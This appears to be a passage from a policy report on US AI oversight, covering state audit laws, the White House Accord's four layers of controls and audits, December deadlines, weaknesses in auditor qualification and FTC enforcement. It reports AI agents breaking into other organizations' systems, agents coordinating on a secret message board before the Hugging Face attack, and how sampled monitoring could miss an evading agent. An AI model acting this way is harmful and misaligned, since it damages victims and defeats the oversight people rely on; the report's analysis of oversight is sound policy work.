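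Congress can replace both states' laws with a federal one, and several bills before it would do so at least in part. Illinois' first audits are not due until 2028 and California's register does not open until 2029, so Congress could act before there is any evidence of whether either law works.

Developers dislike having to meet different requirements in different states. TechNet has pointed to a verification proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut as signs of a growing "patchwork" of rules. OpenAI is more comfortable with state action as long as the laws match, and calls their spread "reverse federalism," according to MultiState. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

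Illinois has prepared for a federal law that leaves state law in place. A developer could meet Illinois' requirements by following federal rules instead, but only if the state finds them substantially equivalent, which would require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois'. A weaker federal standard that coexists with state law therefore could not replace the Illinois audits, but this provision would not preserve them if Congress expressly abolished them.

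## The White House Accord: voluntary audits by the largest developers

Six companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, before Illinois begins requiring audits of frontier developers in 2028. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 and agreed to the hiring date in December, though no law requires them to keep either commitment. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI.

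*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that most of the companies' chief executives signed in person, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers.

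### The four layers

The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
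2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

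The clause about hacking follows incidents at three signatories. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents during testing. Because the controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment, the Accord applies to unreleased models, which a certificate required only for sale would not cover. As written, it would therefore have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

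### A design taken from company accounts

Public companies in the United States already have four similar layers for their finances. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, both systems follow the principle that managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. In finance, however, laws and stock exchange rules support each layer.

| Layer | In the Accord | In company accounts |
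|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company monitors its models | Managers must assess the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify the accounts |
| Internal team | Checks the controls | The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function |
| External auditor | Assesses whether the controls work | The PCAOB registers and inspects the audit firm, which follows common standards and publishes its opinion |
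| Board committee | Receives reports and oversees repairs | Independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the external auditor |

The Accord does not give the board committee power to choose the auditor, so the managers who run the controls could make that choice themselves. Independent directors have less reason than those managers to fear a bad report, although Enron, which had independent directors, shows that they are not a perfect protection.

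Financial auditors who examine a company's internal controls judge both whether the controls are well designed and whether staff carry them out. The Accord only requires an auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer has software review one in ten of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor could confirm that the software does this and report that the control works, even if agents in the other sessions were breaking into another company.

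Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this criticism more generally in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A strict auditor could still comment on a control's design, but a developer that disliked the comments could hire someone else the following year.

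### No common test, and no rule on who may audit

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a single testing method or a common auditor. They left the standards to future meetings, where they will face the usual risk of antitrust suits when competitors set rules together.

The Accord also does not define a qualified auditor, which Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a narrow part of a developer's safeguards and then writes a favorable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system. The evaluator might even have helped design the safeguards. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

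Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties before work begins, published methods, and a separate body to review the quality of their work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so such rules would probably bring it business and keep out some cheaper competitors. Her criticism still holds, because the text contains none of these rules. California's register of AI auditors may not help, since it opens only in 2029 and covers audits of compliance with state law.

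Desai also acknowledges the limits of her own profession. People who test models understand attacks and new abilities, while professional auditors know how to examine records and management. Neither background qualifies someone to judge everything a developer does. She sees progress in a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established type of security audit with technical tests repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch some of the changes that make an older audit misleading, but an auditor under the Accord would also have to examine how a company monitors its models during training.

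### No duty to publish, and no penalty

The companies do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. This matters because outsiders often cannot discover a failure themselves. According to PYMNTS, some of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into over the summer never noticed. If an auditor found such a break-in and reported it only to the developer's board, the victim might still not find out.

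The Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of national security agreements, compares it with those that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) makes with companies whose foreign investors could threaten national security. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. The signatories use "will" only when promising to meet regularly.

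That reading is slightly too harsh, because the Accord also ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this." But a company could claim to be committed for years without hiring anyone, so the dates agreed in December are an improvement.

Earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety from 16 companies, including all the Accord's signatories except xAI. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written shortly after the 2024 election, cites a review that found progress on cybersecurity and on attacking models to find their weaknesses, but less on publicly reporting what the models could do. It is unclear how much of the progress was due to the commitments, since the companies had their own reasons to secure their products. When FedScoop asked all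 16 whether they would keep their promises under the new president, only some explicitly said they would.

### The December deadlines

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes one passage at greater length. Some of the companies' promises are firmer than others.

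| What each company would do | Date | White House wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for its controls | January 31, 2027 | "Committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "Will aim to" |

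The statement sets no date for the technical controls, which are the layer that would stop a model from hacking someone. The companies need only announce by the end of December when they plan to have the controls in place.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards, and those standards could require a different kind of expertise. The first board reviews will probably come too early to use the auditors' findings. Even an audit at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose takes from weeks to a few months, and an auditor who started on December 31 would have only 31 days. The directors could still check that the company had formed its team, hired its auditor and written its standards, but they would mostly have to rely on the managers' account of how well the controls worked.

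Neither the Accord nor CNA's report on the December meeting names any auditors, though the report gives the deadline for hiring them. A company's choice of auditor will reveal a lot about how seriously it takes the promise. A firm that has never tested a frontier model could check whether the right people signed the right forms, but it would struggle to judge whether a monitoring system can catch an agent that is trying to avoid it.

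### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who come from another organization and work inside the company instead of visiting for a single audit. A company could perhaps count these evaluators toward the Accord's third layer, which allows for "an independent external auditor or evaluator."

Embedded evaluators could see things that visitors miss. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its team spent six days at OpenAI and received most of the transcripts only after it questioned the first batch. An embedded evaluator would know what records existed and which to ask for. The agents used their secret message board for several days in July, so an evaluator with access to the right logs might have noticed it before the attack ended.

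Working at a company for months can also make an evaluator less independent. At Boeing, the employees who did certification work for the FAA came under pressure from the company they were supposed to check. An outside evaluator would not depend on the developer for a career in the same way, but could still grow reluctant to embarrass colleagues. The terms would matter a lot, because an evaluator whom the developer could send home, or who needed its permission to publish, would be in a weak position to report anything serious. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

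### The argument over self-policing

The administration presents the Accord as an alternative to regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The administration also argues that the United States is in a race with China and should not adopt rules that slow its developers down.

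A better argument for self-policing is that it can start quickly. The companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while Congress has passed nothing. The National Law Review adds that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, and that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack. Illinois will require the largest developers to have auditors in 2028 anyway, so starting early would give developers and auditors practice.

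These are good reasons to begin with a voluntary scheme, but they don't show that a law will be unnecessary later. Congress could require a competent audit and leave the technical methods to standards that experts update. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, companies will need to spend more on oversight, while a careless company will find it easier to conceal its failings with a superficial audit.

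A compulsory audit would also cover companies that did not sign the Accord. Under the Accord, a developer that spends heavily on audits has to compete with others that spend nothing, and it can cut back without breaking any law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weakness before it required outside certification. The Accord at least includes outside auditors from the beginning.

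Some signatories do not see the accord as final. Amodei called it "a start," and the text says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same ideas. The public would probably support more than self-policing. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

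### How a broken promise could become illegal

A company may face legal action for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces the act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. No general federal law requires companies to have a privacy policy, for example, but the FTC can act against a company that publishes one and then ignores it.

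Facebook, now Meta, is the best-known case. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep their information private, then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it had to accept a 20-year order that included regular outside assessments of its privacy controls. In 2019 it paid $5 billion after the FTC found that it had broken the order.

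The outside assessments did not prevent the later violations. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. The next year, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. PwC had been asked whether Facebook's controls worked as the company described them, and the Accord's auditors will be asked much the same question.

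The FTC could use its power over deceptive claims against an AI developer, but it would need a clear claim. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken its promise of "robust" controls, and much easier to prove that it had not hired an auditor. The December dates come from a White House statement, so the FTC would probably prefer to rely on a company's own words to its customers. An advertisement saying that independent auditors had approved a developer's safeguards could be deceptive even if an audit took place, for example because the auditors had designed those safeguards or examined only a small part of them.

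This kind of enforcement gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, because a company that makes a precise promise is easier to sue than one that makes a vague promise or none. The FTC's power over unfair practices does not depend on a promise, so it could reach companies that never signed. But the agency would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. That would be difficult to show for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

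The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. The investigation began before any of the Accord's deadlines, so it is more likely to concern the companies' past conduct, including the summer's break-ins, than their new promises.

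FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he will strictly enforce existing law. But his agency has not been independent of the White House since *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a president who wanted the Accord to look successful could discourage a case against a signatory. Critics may also cite a report in The Straits Times that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that the FTC would treat OpenAI leniently, but a regulator whom the president could not dismiss would be easier to trust.

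### The Super Intelligence Force

When he announced the Accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton that has 120 days to report on AI. Ferguson is one of its leaders, along with Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The force must consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others.

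According to Baker Botts, its job includes working out whether and how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. This could matter more than the Accord's own terms. If a developer's model hacked a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want to know whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer had not carried out controls it had publicly called critical, that would be useful evidence against it.

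The force's members helped the six companies settle their deadlines in December, which was awkward because Ferguson's own agency was investigating leading companies in the same industry at the time. The force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027, within days of the companies' first board reviews, so members will probably have to write most of it before they know how those reviews went.
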